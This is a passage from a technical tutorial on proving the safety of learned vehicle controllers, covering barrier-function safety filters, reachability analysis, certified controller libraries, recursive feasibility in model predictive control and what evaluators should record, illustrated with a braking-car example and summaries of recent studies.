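Nothing in this argument depends on how the controller chooses its braking. Engineers can therefore take an arbitrary learned controller $\pi$ and correct its output whenever it breaks the condition. Suppose that the input enters the vehicle's motion linearly, as $\dot x = f_0(x) + g(x)u$, which holds for many vehicles. Then the condition is a linear inequality in $u$, and the safety filter solves

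$$\min_{u \in U} \ \|u - \pi(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f_0(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\gamma h(x),$$

where $U$ is the set of inputs that the vehicle can deliver. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. Ames and colleagues note that a walking robot and scale cars have run controllers of this form 200 to 1,000 times a second.

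With one barrier function and no input limits, the filter does not even need a solver. Gacsi, Cohen and Molnar (2025), in *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions*, give the solution as a formula. If $\pi(x)$ meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it adds the smallest correction that makes up the shortfall. For the braking car this means

$$b = \max\left\{\pi(x),\ a\left(1 - \frac{\gamma h}{v}\right)\right\}.$$

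If the network proposes braking at 0.5 m/s² when the car is 40 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, the filter applies 2 m/s² instead. If the network proposes 3 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter makes even the controller that never brakes safe, because the car approaches the obstacle ever more slowly without touching it.

The certificate covers the network and the filter together. It depends on $h$, the vehicle model and the measured state, so a developer can retrain the network without repeating the proof. The theorem assumes that the filtered command is continuous in the state, so a decision tree, whose output jumps at every threshold, would need a separate argument.

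Some designers have an invariant set but no formula for a margin. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that filters built on such sets usually intervene only at the boundary. For convex sets, they compute a margin from the factor that scales the set so that its boundary passes through the current state. A single parameter then sets how early the filter acts. Other filters plan a backup manoeuvre ahead instead of checking how fast the margin changes. Barrier functions have also been applied to full-size aircraft, including the F-16 in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026).

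### Computing the recoverable set

The braking car has a formula for its stopping distance, but there is usually no such formula for a car that can steer and brake at the same time on a curved road. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the margin numerically instead. It is named after the partial differential equation that describes the calculation in continuous time.

Let $\ell(x)$ be a number that is negative exactly when the state violates the specification, such as the distance $d$. The value function $V(x)$ is the smallest $\ell$ that the vehicle will ever meet if the controller always chooses the best input and the disturbance always does the most harm. The computation starts from $V_0 = \ell$ and looks one step further ahead in each round:

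$$V_{n+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u \in U}\ \min_{w \in W}\ V_n\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

The inner minimum is taken over disturbances to cover the worst case, the maximum is taken over inputs to find the best response to it, and the outer minimum accounts for a violation at the current step. $V_n$ covers the next $n$ steps. It never increases as $n$ grows, and its limit is $V$.

The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the recoverable set against every disturbance in $W$. For the braking car in continuous time without disturbances, $V$ is the earlier margin $d - v^2/(2a)$. At a speed of 20 m/s, the margin is 15 m when the distance $d$ is 40 m. It falls to −5 m when $d$ is 20 m, so no controller can keep the car safe from that state.

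If only the set matters, a simpler recursion is enough. *Failure-Aware Iterative Learning of State-Control Invariant Sets* (Amine, Kokolakis and colleagues, 2026) describes it for vehicles without disturbances. The recursion starts with the constraint set and removes every state from which no admissible input leads back into the set. This may leave other states without such an input, so the recursion repeats this step until a round removes nothing. In the version of the braking task with steps of 0.1 seconds and constant speed within each step, the first round removes cars at 20 m/s that are closer than 2 m. The second raises this limit to 3.92 m. After 25 rounds the limit reaches 26 m, the stopping distance in that model, and stays there.

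A filter needs to know which inputs keep the vehicle inside the safe set, but the recursion on sets does not record them. Amine and colleagues therefore run the recursion on pairs of state and input. They also show that, for vehicles with linear dynamics and flat-sided constraint sets, an algorithm can learn the resulting set of pairs from recorded failures, without a model of the vehicle. They tested this on a mass pushed along a line, the simplest system of this kind.

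Memory limits Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, because the computer has to store $V$ on a grid that covers the states. With 100 points per state variable, two variables need 10,000 values and five need 10 billion, or about 80 gigabytes. A drone's 12 variables would need $10^{24}$ values. *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (Yin, So and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about five variables.

### Why a learned value function is not a proof

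A neural network can represent $V$ without a grid. Training adjusts the network until it roughly satisfies the recursion at sampled states. Yin and colleagues drop the search for the best input and train the network to predict how close the vehicle will come to a violation under a given controller. Their planner, which they tested on a one-fifth-scale car, uses this prediction as a barrier function. They describe the learned function as approximate, and say they gave up an exact guarantee so that the method could handle general vehicle models.

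Training reduces the network's mean error over sampled states, but a proof needs the barrier condition to hold at every state. Average returns have the same limitation. If the network overestimates the braking car's margin by 1 m, it classifies a car travelling at 20 m/s, 24 m from the obstacle, as recoverable, although that car will hit the obstacle at 4 m/s under full braking.

A much smaller error can also do harm, because the condition depends on the slope of $h$ as well as its value. Suppose the learned margin is correct except for a ripple of 0.1 m that repeats every metre of distance, which would be barely visible on a plot next to the true function. The slope of $h$ with respect to $d$ should be 1, but the ripple raises it to about 1.63 in places. Where this happens on the boundary, the condition requires braking of $1.63 \times 8 = 13$ m/s², and the filter has no solution.

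A learned function becomes a certificate only after verification software has proved that the function itself meets the condition over the whole set. Until then, it is a well-informed guess at where the safe set lies. The same caution applies when a network only speeds up a filter. Wabersich and colleagues offer such a network for computers too slow to solve their filter exactly, but their guarantee covers only the exact version.

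### Choosing only among certified controllers

A designer can restrict what the learner may choose instead of correcting its output. Suppose a library contains finitely many hand-designed controllers, each of which keeps the vehicle in the same set $S$. A network that only selects from this library cannot take the vehicle out of $S$, however badly it selects, so it may even explore at random during training.

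Tsai, Zahed and colleagues tested this in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (April 2026) on a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a point and hover. Each controller in the library multiplies the tracking error by a different set of gains, which determine how strongly the drone corrects. They compared the trained network with two versions that chose a controller at random 10% or 30% of the time, and with purely random selection. None of the four violated a limit in any of its 40 runs. The mean return fell from −1,873 for the trained network to −2,353 for random selection, and the number of switches between controllers rose from 27 to 987 in a run of about 1,000 steps.

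The proof in the April study has a gap. It gives each controller its own Lyapunov function and therefore its own invariant set, an ellipsoid in the space of tracking errors. A state inside one controller's ellipsoid may lie outside another's, so switching at the wrong moments can increase the error even though each controller alone would reduce it. The 160 clean runs are evidence that this did not happen in the simulator, but the theorem does not rule it out.

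Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, the September study, closes the gap by requiring one function for the whole library. If $z$ is the tracking error and $\dot z = A_i z$ its motion under controller $i$, the researchers look for positive definite matrices $P$ and $Q$ with

$$A_i^\top P + P A_i \preceq -Q \quad \text{for every } i .$$

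Then $z^\top P z$ falls whichever controller is active, and switching does not change its value. The planned flight path acts as a disturbance that pushes the error outwards. The set $S = \{z : z^\top P z \le \rho\}$ is invariant if $\rho$ is large enough for the fall to outweigh this push at the edge of $S$. But $\rho$ must also be small enough for $S$ to fit inside the tracking limits.

A single $P$ works for all 81 controllers in the library. In 700 simulations that started at 5% to 90% of the boundary value $\rho$, some with random switching, the vehicle never left $S$. Within the library, the trained network had a hovering error of 10.9 mm, compared with 13.3 mm for the fixed controller in the middle of the range.

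For comparison, they built a second library with a wider range of gains. Each of its 81 controllers is stable on its own, but the same calculation found no common $P$. The table shows the share of runs that stayed within physical limits on height, sideways distance and tilt.

| Condition | Fixed controller | Network, certified library | Network, uncertified library |
|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 100% | 100% | 100% |
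| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensor delay of 60 ms | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Delay, wind, noise and model errors together | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Sensor delay of 100 ms | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tsai and colleagues say that the proof assumes no delay, no model error and motors that never reach their limits. Under those conditions, the tests showed no detectable difference between the two libraries. The difference at 60 ms is large, but the certificate may not have caused it, because the uncertified library includes faster controllers, and fast corrections generally tolerate less delay. A fairer comparison would use two libraries with the same range of speeds.

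The method also limits the network's performance to that of the best sequence of controllers from the prepared library of 81, and a more varied library is less likely to have a common $P$.

### Training a network and its invariant set together

When a network commands the vehicle directly, without a filter or library, the proof must involve the network's weights. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) makes the proof part of the training. The designer first chooses a polytope, a set with flat faces, and training then looks for a network that makes this set invariant.

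A box that limits position and velocity separately, though a natural first choice, is not invariant under any controller. Take a vehicle on a line with position $p$, velocity $s$ and acceleration $u$, and the box in which both $p$ and $s$ lie between −1 and 1. At the corner $p = 1$, $s = 1$, the vehicle is at the edge and moving outwards, so it leaves the box whatever the value of $u$.

Adding the requirement that $p + s$ also lie between −1 and 1 cuts off that corner. With the controller $u = -2p - 3s$, one can check the faces by hand:

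- On the face $p = 1$, the new limit forces $s \le 0$, so the position does not increase.
- On the face $s = 1$, it forces $p$ to lie between −1 and 0, so the acceleration is at most −1.
- On the face $p + s = 1$, the sum changes at the rate $s + u = -2(p + s) = -2$.

The opposite faces follow by symmetry. The motion never points outwards, so the polytope is invariant.

When a network replaces this simple formula, the rate varies from point to point on a face. Harapanahalli and Coogan use a network verifier to bound the network's output over the whole face, then combine the bounds with the vehicle model. To do this, they describe the vehicle by one coordinate per pair of opposite faces, which turns the polytope into a box in a higher-dimensional space. The proof then consists of evaluating one function at one point and checking the signs of the result. This takes little enough computation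 to repeat after every training step. A penalty pushes the signs in the right direction, and training can stop once they are all correct.

The largest test was a line of 28 simulated vehicles with 56 states, in which each vehicle's acceleration could deviate by 10% from the command. Preparation and training together took about 25 minutes. A grid with only two points per state would have needed $2^{56}$, or about 70 million billion, points. The calculation avoids this growth because the number of faces rises only in proportion to the number of vehicles. But each vehicle has very simple dynamics, so the test is stronger evidence that the method can handle many states than that it can handle complicated motion.

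On a segway model with three states and 2% uncertainty in each parameter, the method took 150 seconds, while an earlier method that samples the boundary of the set took 2,758 seconds. However, the faster method's invariant set had only about a hundredth of the volume, which makes it nearly five times narrower in each direction. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect this is because they fixed the shape of the polytope in advance, while the earlier method adapts its set during training.

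### How correct proofs fail on the vehicle

Each of these proofs can be free of mathematical errors and still describe a vehicle that does not exist. The commonest case is a vehicle with unlimited brakes. Suppose a designer uses the distance itself as the margin, $h = d$. Its rate of change is $-v$, in which the braking does not appear, so the filter has nothing to adjust. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes, even unlimited actuators cannot enforce such a condition. The popular remedy, a high-order barrier function, combines the distance with its rate of change, for example as

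$$h_2 = \gamma_1 d - v .$$

The braking now appears in the derivative, $\dot h_2 = b - \gamma_1 v$. With $\gamma_1 = 1$ per second, the set $h_2 \ge 0$ includes a car at 20 m and 20 m/s, which cannot stop in time. The proof still holds if $U$ has no limits, because the filter then commands 20 m/s² of braking there. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) prevents this mistake by requiring in its definition that, at every state, some input within $U$ satisfies the condition.

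Ames and colleagues ran into this problem when they simulated a cruise control that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. Their first filter kept the distance but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration, because the barrier function did not account for them. They then derived a new barrier function that includes the braking limit. Adding the limit only to the quadratic program would not have been enough, since the program may then have no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the region in which a solution exists for vehicles with linear dynamics.

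If the design ignores input limits, the problem shows up in tests before any collision, when the filter commands more braking than the brakes can deliver or the solver finds no solution. A tester should log both events and start some runs at the edge of $S$ at high speed, where the required braking is greatest.

Another mismatch is that $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$ is a continuous-time condition, while a computer holds each command until its next step. Suppose the braking car has $\gamma = 20$ per second and steps of 0.1 seconds. At 26 m and 20 m/s the margin is 1 m, and the formula gives $8 \times (1 - 20/20) = 0$, so the filter allows the car to coast. One step later the car is at 24 m, still moving at 20 m/s, and can no longer stop in time. With $\gamma = 1$ the margin shrinks by at most a tenth per step, so it never becomes negative. In this example the filter is safe as long as $\gamma$ times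 the step length is at most 1.

For other vehicles, the designer needs a condition on the next state, such as $h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1 - \gamma \Delta t)\, h(x_k)$, where $\Delta t$ is the step length. Yin and colleagues explain that this condition is harder to satisfy and generally no longer linear in the input, so the simple quadratic program does not apply. In a test, this fault shows up as a command that jumps from zero to the maximum within one step. Rerunning the test from the same starting states with a shorter step should eliminate the violations.

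Yuceel, Tchalakov and Mitra (2026), in *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization*, avoid the mismatch by certifying commands that the controller holds over fixed intervals. Every 0.02 seconds, their controller selects one of a small number of prepared command sequences for a simulated drone with 12 state variables. Their proof encloses all the states the drone can reach in that time, but it applies to a simplified model in which polynomials replace the trigonometric functions.

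Even so, up to 0.01% of simulated runs (ten in 100,000) left the set under certified controllers. The simulations used the same simplified model as the proof, so a real exit would mean that the theorem or its implementation is wrong. Yuceel and colleagues attribute the exits to the simulator's numerical integration, which approximates the motion in short steps and adds a small error at each one. This explanation is plausible, and repeating the failed runs with a finer integration step would show whether it is correct.

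Delay is harder to find, because a cautious filter can prevent a crash despite it. Suppose the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late and $h$ does not account for this. A car that approaches from 60 m with $\gamma = 1$ still stops in time, because the filter brakes early enough to keep the margin above zero. But the certificate also covers a car at 25 m and 20 m/s, where $h = 0$. That car travels 4 m before its brakes respond and hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. Subtracting the extra distance, $0.2v$, from the margin fixes this. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites general versions of the condition for delayed inputs and for commands held between steps.

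Testers can expose a delay problem by starting the vehicle at the edge of $S$ or by increasing the delay until the vehicle fails. The second test also measures how much delay the vehicle can tolerate. In the September study by Tsai and colleagues, the certified library had no failures at a delay of 60 ms but no safe runs at 100 ms, so a modest increase in sensor delay could eliminate the safety margin.

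The last weakness is that an invariant set can be too small to be useful, though this never causes a violation. The designer can repair the high-order barrier function above by lowering $\gamma_1$ to 0.4 per second, which keeps the required braking within 8 m/s² at speeds up to 20 m/s. But a car at 20 m/s is then in the set only if it is at least 50 m from the obstacle, which is twice its stopping distance. With a rate constant of 1 per second in the filter, the car has to start braking at 70 m.

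Gacsi and colleagues found a similar problem with backstepping, a method that builds a barrier function around a reference velocity known to be safe. The standard version reduces the margin whenever the vehicle's velocity differs from this reference, even if the vehicle is moving away from the obstacle. Their version reduces the margin only if the difference is dangerous. In pendulum simulations, this gave a much larger safe set, but also slightly larger and more abrupt inputs.

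A vehicle with a tiny invariant set $S$ will get a perfect score on a test that counts violations, provided every run starts inside $S$. The tester should instead count how many states recorded in ordinary driving lie in $S$, and how often the filter overrides the controller. If most of the recorded states lie outside $S$, the certificate does not cover most of the driving.

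## Proving that the controller always has a safe move left

A barrier function requires a formula, or at least a stored table, for the vehicle's remaining margin. Model predictive control needs neither, because it searches for a new safe plan at every step. But a later search may fail to find one. Recursive feasibility rules this out, and the usual proof is short.

### A plan that exists now but not later

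From the measured state $x_0$, the controller solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \ \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} q(x_i,u_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in X,\quad u_i\in U,$$

where $q$ is the cost of one step and $N$ the horizon. The vehicle carries out only $u_0$ before the controller plans again from the new state, so it seldom carries out a whole plan as the solver computed it.

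Suppose the braking car is 24 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and plans one second ahead. Under full braking, it covers 16 m in that second and ends 8 m from the obstacle at 12 m/s. This plan satisfies every constraint, but the car needs 9 m to stop from 12 m/s. If the car brakes fully from the start, the planner keeps finding collision-free plans for one second. A tenth of a second later it finds none, and the car then goes on to hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. The outcome is worse if the planner minimizes braking, because its best one-second plan at 24 m is to coast.

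A longer horizon would solve the problem for this car. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds, so a controller that plans slightly further ahead than that will detect the collision. But for most vehicles, nobody knows in advance how long the horizon must be, and computing time grows with its length.

### Ending every plan in an invariant set

The standard cure adds one constraint, $x_N \in S_f$. The terminal set $S_f$ lies inside the constraint set and comes with a backup rule $\kappa$ that keeps the vehicle there:

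$$x \in S_f \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x)\in U \ \text{ and } \ f(x,\kappa(x))\in S_f .$$

Suppose the solver has found inputs $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ that lead through $x_1,\dots,x_N$, with $x_N$ in $S_f$. The vehicle applies $u_0$ and, if the prediction is right, arrives at $x_1$. The following sequence is then a valid plan for the next step:

$$u_1,\ u_2,\ \dots,\ u_{N-1},\ \kappa(x_N).$$

The new plan's first $N-1$ inputs lead through $x_2,\dots,x_N$, which satisfied the constraints in the old plan. The appended input is admissible and leads to another state in $S_f$, because the backup rule keeps the vehicle in that set. So the new problem has a solution, and the same argument applies at every later step. The solver may well find a better plan, but the proof only requires that this one exists.

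For the braking car, let $S_f$ be the states with $d \ge v^2/16$ and let $\kappa$ be full braking. The planner looks ahead two steps of half a second each, and the car starts 30 m away at 20 m/s. A plan that brakes at 4 and then 8 m/s² ends at 12.5 m and 14 m/s, where the car needs 12.25 m to stop. After the first step, the car is at 20.5 m and 18 m/s. The shifted plan brakes at 8 m/s² for the remaining step and the appended one, and ends at 6.5 m and 10 m/s, where the car needs 6.25 m to stop. From 24 m and 20 m/s, no plan meets the terminal constraint, so the planner detects the danger while the car is still a second away from running out of collision-free plans.

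The terminal set also determines how many states have a plan. The table compares three one-second planners over all combinations of speeds up to 20 m/s and distances up to 100 m.

| Where the plan must end | Share of states with a plan | Recursively feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere short of the obstacle | 93.5% | No |
| Where the car can still stop | 91.7% | Yes |
| At a standstill | 39.5% | Yes |

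The planner without a terminal constraint accepts the largest share of states only because it includes states in which a collision is already unavoidable. The planner that must end at a standstill is safe but finds no plan above 8 m/s, even on an empty road, because the car cannot stop from a higher speed within the one-second horizon. A longer horizon or a larger terminal set would let it plan at higher speeds.

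### Disturbances and other road users

The proof assumes that the car reaches $x_1$. Suppose the car has 25 m left to stop and is moving at 20 m/s, but its brakes deliver 6.4 m/s² instead of the commanded 8. The plan predicts that after one second the car will have 9 m left and be moving at 12 m/s, which is just inside the terminal set. The car actually has 8.2 m left and is moving at 13.6 m/s, so it needs more than 11 m to stop.

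A robust version therefore plans for a set of states. Every state the vehicle could reach under any disturbance in $W$ must satisfy the constraints, and every possible final state must lie in a terminal set that is invariant under the same disturbances. For the braking car, using a deceleration of 6.4 m/s² throughout is enough, as in the barrier function for weak brakes.

In traffic, much of the uncertainty comes from other people. Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments*, predict at each step all the positions that a pedestrian could reach, and plan around them. Their proof requires that the region predicted for a given moment contain the region predicted for the same moment one step later. Otherwise, new information could make the shifted plan unsafe. Their terminal set consists of the states in which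 the car stands still, and they assume that pedestrians do not walk into a stopped car. They leave harder cases, such as stopping in the middle of a crossroads, to later work.

In their first simulation, the condition on predictions does not hold. A pedestrian is hidden behind a wall, and the controller plans only around people it has detected. It detects the pedestrian after about 1.5 seconds and brakes fully, but still hits them. In a second simulation, the controller assumes somebody may step out from behind the wall. It slows down on the approach and gives way to the pedestrian, and if nobody appears, it drives on without stopping.

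Batkovic and colleagues then ran the controller on a Volvo XC90 on a closed test track. The car turned left at an intersection with a crosswalk before and after the turn. It stopped for a pedestrian at the first crosswalk and passed the second before another pedestrian reached it. Each plan covered five seconds, while stopping from the speed limit of 55 km/h takes about three seconds plus the brakes' response time. A laptop solved up to three optimisation problems at once, one for each choice of whom to let pass, and needed at most 40 of the 50 milliseconds available per step.

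The car located itself by satellite navigation and had no working system for recognising people, so the pedestrians were simulated. The drive shows that a real car can run this kind of optimisation in time, but it could not test whether real pedestrians stay within the predicted regions, as the proof requires. The prediction model assumes that pedestrians keep to pavements and crosswalks and obey the traffic rules.

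### A model that is still being learned

When a controller updates its vehicle model as it drives, a plan that was safe under the old model may be unsafe under the new one. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a set of models that can only shrink. A Gaussian process provides a confidence band around its estimate, and the set contains every model that fits inside all the bands computed so far. Each plan must satisfy the constraints for every model in the set and end in a terminal set that is invariant for all of them. Because updates never add models, a plan that was safe before an update remains safe after it. The terminal set may grow but not shrink.

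With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true vehicle stays in the set of models throughout the run. In that case every optimisation problem has a solution and no constraint is violated. The risk $\delta$ applies to the whole run, which is a much stronger guarantee than a risk of $\delta$ at every step.

Before learning starts, the developer must supply a bound on how irregular the unknown motion can be, a bound on the noise, and an initial safe set within which the controller can steer the vehicle from any state to any other. The developer cannot confirm the first bound from data, because a model can fit every measurement and still vary sharply between them. The implementation also represents the set of models by a finite number of samples, so a certifier needs a separate argument that the samples cover the set.

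Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, reduce the computation by confining the uncertainty to the last layer of a neural network that predicts the system's behaviour. The bounds on its output can only tighten, and recursive feasibility again holds with high probability. They tested the method on a simulated district heating network. It needs less computation because it assumes that all the other layers are exactly right, which would be a risky assumption for a model of tyres on a wet road.

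Learning about other drivers can instead enlarge the range of behavior a planner must allow for. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a nearby driver might do by enclosing the accelerations observed so far in an ellipse. When the driver does something new, the ellipse grows, and so does the region the driver's car could reach. The proof by Batkovic and colleagues excludes this kind of change. The planner computes a contingency trajectory alongside the normal one, but the method is compatible with a worst-case analysis only if the initial data already include the driver's most extreme inputs. Because the ellipse never shrinks, the car must then plan for the worst from the start and loses the efficiency that learning was supposed to provide.

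### A safety filter that plans ahead

Nothing in the proof of recursive feasibility depends on the cost $q$. Engineers can therefore replace it with the distance from a learned controller's proposal $\pi(x_0)$ and keep all the constraints:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \ \|u_0-\pi(x_0)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the same constraints, including } x_N\in S_f .$$

This is a predictive safety filter. Like the barrier-function filter, it works with any network and changes the proposed input as little as possible, but it intervenes only when no valid plan begins with that input. The guarantee holds if a valid plan exists at the start.

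Suppose a network never brakes and the predictive filter acts every 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s, the filter lets the car coast as long as it is at least 27 m from the obstacle, because one more step without braking still leaves the 25 m it needs to stop. If a step begins at 26 m, the filter brakes at about 4 m/s², then at the full 8 m/s² from the next step on. The barrier-function filter with $\gamma = 1$ would start braking at 45 m. The predictive filter therefore leaves the network more freedom but intervenes more abruptly.

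Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, added a penalty on rapid changes of input for this reason. They tested the filter on a 1:28-scale race car on a track 0.8 m wide, with plans covering 0.75 seconds. The filter kept the car on the track when a person with a joystick deliberately failed to steer round corners and swerved towards the wall. It also protected the car while a small network learned to imitate an expert controller. At first the network cut corners and the filter often had to intervene, but after a few rounds of training it hardly had to.

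The terminal set was an ellipsoid around steady driving along the centre line. Tearle and colleagues ran a search from 1,000 random starting points for states in the set from which the car would leave it, and found none. This is good evidence of invariance, though such a search can miss a counterexample. The calculation also assumes constant curvature, but the track's curvature jumps between segments. Tearle and colleagues acknowledge that invariance does not strictly hold at these jumps, and report that the car handled them in practice.

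*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar filter to correct a network that plans the path of a drifting car in simulation. The optimisation problem, as stated in the paper, has no terminal set, so the shifted plan may lack a valid last step and the proof does not apply.

### Softened constraints

In the race car's filter, the track limits and the terminal constraint were soft, meaning that the solver may violate them at a price. For the braking car, a soft constraint would read

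$$d_i \ge -s_i, \qquad s_i \ge 0,$$

with a penalty on the slack $s_i$ in the cost. The problem now has a solution in every state, including those in which a crash is certain. Engineers soften constraints for a good reason, because a car that is about to leave the track by a centimetre still needs a steering command. But the fact that the solver always returns an answer no longer shows that a safe plan exists.

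In the simulated collision with the hidden pedestrian, for example, the optimisation problem remained solvable even though the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian, because Batkovic and colleagues had softened the collision constraint. A log of solver failures would not have recorded anything unusual.

Batkovic and colleagues used an exact penalty, which keeps the slack at zero whenever the original problem has a solution, provided the penalty's weight is large enough. A positive slack then means that no plan satisfied the original constraints. With a quadratic penalty, the slack can be slightly positive even when a safe plan exists, because the penalty for a tiny violation is close to zero.

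### A hundred clean runs without a proof

Some learned controllers propose several manoeuvres at once, each with a probability. An ordinary filter follows the most probable one and may get stuck if an obstacle blocks that manoeuvre. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) presents a filter that instead looks for the feasible trajectory with the highest probability density under the whole mixture.

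They tested the filter in 100 simulated parking scenarios with four possible goals. In half of them, a wall blocked the goals that the controller initially preferred. The car reached a goal in 98 scenarios with one-second plans and 99 with two-second plans, and it never collided with anything. With an ordinary filter, the car also had no collisions, but it never reached a goal when the wall was present.

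Jun and Joa state that their formulation does not guarantee recursive feasibility, and they name terminal sets as future work. By the $3/N$ rule, 100 runs without a collision give 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 3% in scenarios like these. The runs at the two horizons do not count as 200 independent runs, because both sets used the same scenarios.

The vehicle model makes the clean record even less informative. In this model, the car reaches any commanded speed within one step, so it can go from 3 m/s to a standstill in 0.1 seconds. Suppose the filter has found a plan and the car has carried out the first step. If the filter then commands zero speed, the car rolls on for one more step, to a position the filter already checked as part of the old plan, and stays there. With fixed obstacles and an exact model, a safe plan therefore always exists, although the solver might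 fail to find it.

A car at 20 m/s has no such escape, because it needs 2.5 seconds to stop, which is longer than either horizon. Without a terminal set, the filter could accept a plan that leads to an unavoidable crash. More parking runs would not reveal this weakness, because it cannot occur in the model. An engineer who tried to write the proof would find it immediately, because the proof requires naming the backup input at the end of the plan.

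### Networks that replace the optimiser

Jun and Joa's filter takes about 80 milliseconds per step on a fast desktop computer. Approximate MPC avoids such delays by training a network to reproduce the optimiser's output, but it loses the feasibility proof because the network returns a single input instead of a plan that can be shifted to the next step. At the edge of the feasible set, even a small error can cause a collision. At 20 m/s and 25 m from the obstacle, the optimiser commands 8 m/s² of braking. A network whose output is always 0.1 m/s² too low hits the obstacle at 2.2 m/s.

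One remedy is to treat the network's error as a disturbance and give the original optimiser enough margin to tolerate it. This requires a bound on the error that holds in every state. Wu and Drgoňa (2026) report in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* that such guarantees have been probabilistic for neural networks, while methods with deterministic bounds scale poorly to vehicles with many states. The alternative is to keep a filter or a feasibility check running on the vehicle, which loses some of the network's speed.

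Their paper aims for a deterministic guarantee from training alone. In differentiable predictive control, the network does not imitate an optimiser. The software simulates the network and the vehicle model together over $N$ steps, calculates how each weight affects the cost and the constraint violations, and adjusts the weights accordingly. A second stage of training pushes every simulated run to satisfy

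$$r(x) = h\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) - (1-\eta)\,h(x) > 0, \qquad 0<\eta\le 1,$$

which is the barrier condition for discrete steps. As in a softened constraint, a slack variable absorbs violations during training, and it must be zero on every run at the end.

The proof extends this condition from the training runs to nearby states. If $r$ equals $\beta$ at a training state and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it cannot become negative within a distance of $\beta/L$. The network's next move is therefore safe throughout a ball of that radius around each training state. If these balls cover all the safe states that the vehicle can reach at each step, the network needs neither an optimiser nor a filter.

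Wu and Drgoňa prove that a finite number of balls is enough, but they describe this as an existence result, and the number can be enormous. Suppose each ball has a radius of 0.05 and every state variable ranges over an interval of length 2. With two variables, a grid of 841 balls covers the region. With the 12 variables of a quadcopter, covering the region takes more than $10^{19}$ balls.

Their quadcopter network, trained from 16 starting states on a linearised model, reached the target in all 2,000 test runs. The theorem is unlikely to explain this success, because 16 balls could cover a 12-dimensional region only if each were nearly as large as the region. In another test, a simulated robot trained to cross 1,000 maps with random obstacles had no violations on 1,000 new maps, which puts the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The experiments measured how often violations occurred,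 but not whether the balls covered the reachable states.

Wu and Drgoňa conclude that more training data can never make violations more likely, because new balls are added to the old ones. But retraining on more data produces a different network, and the old balls may no longer be valid for it. The safety guarantee also covers all time, while the covering condition concerns only $N$ steps, so the proof appears to need a further argument that the vehicle is back in a covered state after step $N$.

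The paper therefore restores a conditional guarantee. A developer who can show zero slack on every training run, a valid constant $L$ and complete coverage has a proof for the steps covered. Meeting these conditions may be practical for a system with two or three state variables. For larger systems, the theorem mainly helps a certifier identify which evidence is missing.

### What an evaluator should record

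An evaluator should first measure the share of the operating domain in which the optimisation problem has a solution, by drawing states from the whole domain, including states recorded in ordinary driving, and solving the original problem, without slack, once for each. A small share, like the 39.5% in the table, means that the certificate does not cover most of the domain. If the recoverable set is known, a share larger than that set's share of the domain is also a warning sign, because the planner then accepts some states from which it cannot save the vehicle.

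An evaluator should count three kinds of solver failure separately: problems with no solution, searches that ended without an answer, and answers that came too late. After each failure, the evaluator can test whether the shifted previous plan still satisfies the constraints. If it does, a safe plan existed and the solver did not return one in time. If it doesn't, the vehicle or its surroundings violated the proof's assumptions, and the evaluator should be able to tell which from the log.

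Computing times must be measured on the vehicle's own computer and include the slowest steps, because a moving car, unlike a simulator, cannot wait for a late answer. In one set of Jun and Joa's scenarios, the filter took 81 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 7 milliseconds. The time step was 100 milliseconds. The solvers in the Volvo and the miniature race car save time by improving the previous plan a little at each step instead of optimising to the end. Such a plan may satisfy the constraints only approximately, so the log should include its largest violation.

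When constraints are softened, the evaluator should record which ones had positive slack, how large the slack was and how long it lasted. A 2 cm slack on the distance to a pedestrian is more serious than a 2 cm slack on a comfort margin, even if the solver returns a success status for both.

The last item is how often the vehicle used its fallback, and for how many steps in a row. When the solver fails, the computer can apply the next input from the old plan. In the Volvo, a fresh plan would last five seconds, after which only the backup rule remains. The vehicle also drives without corrections while it follows an old plan, so the error grows with every step unless the plan allowed for disturbances. If the fallback is in control for much of the drive, the evaluator should test it as a controller in its own right.

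## Proving that the vehicle returns to its target state

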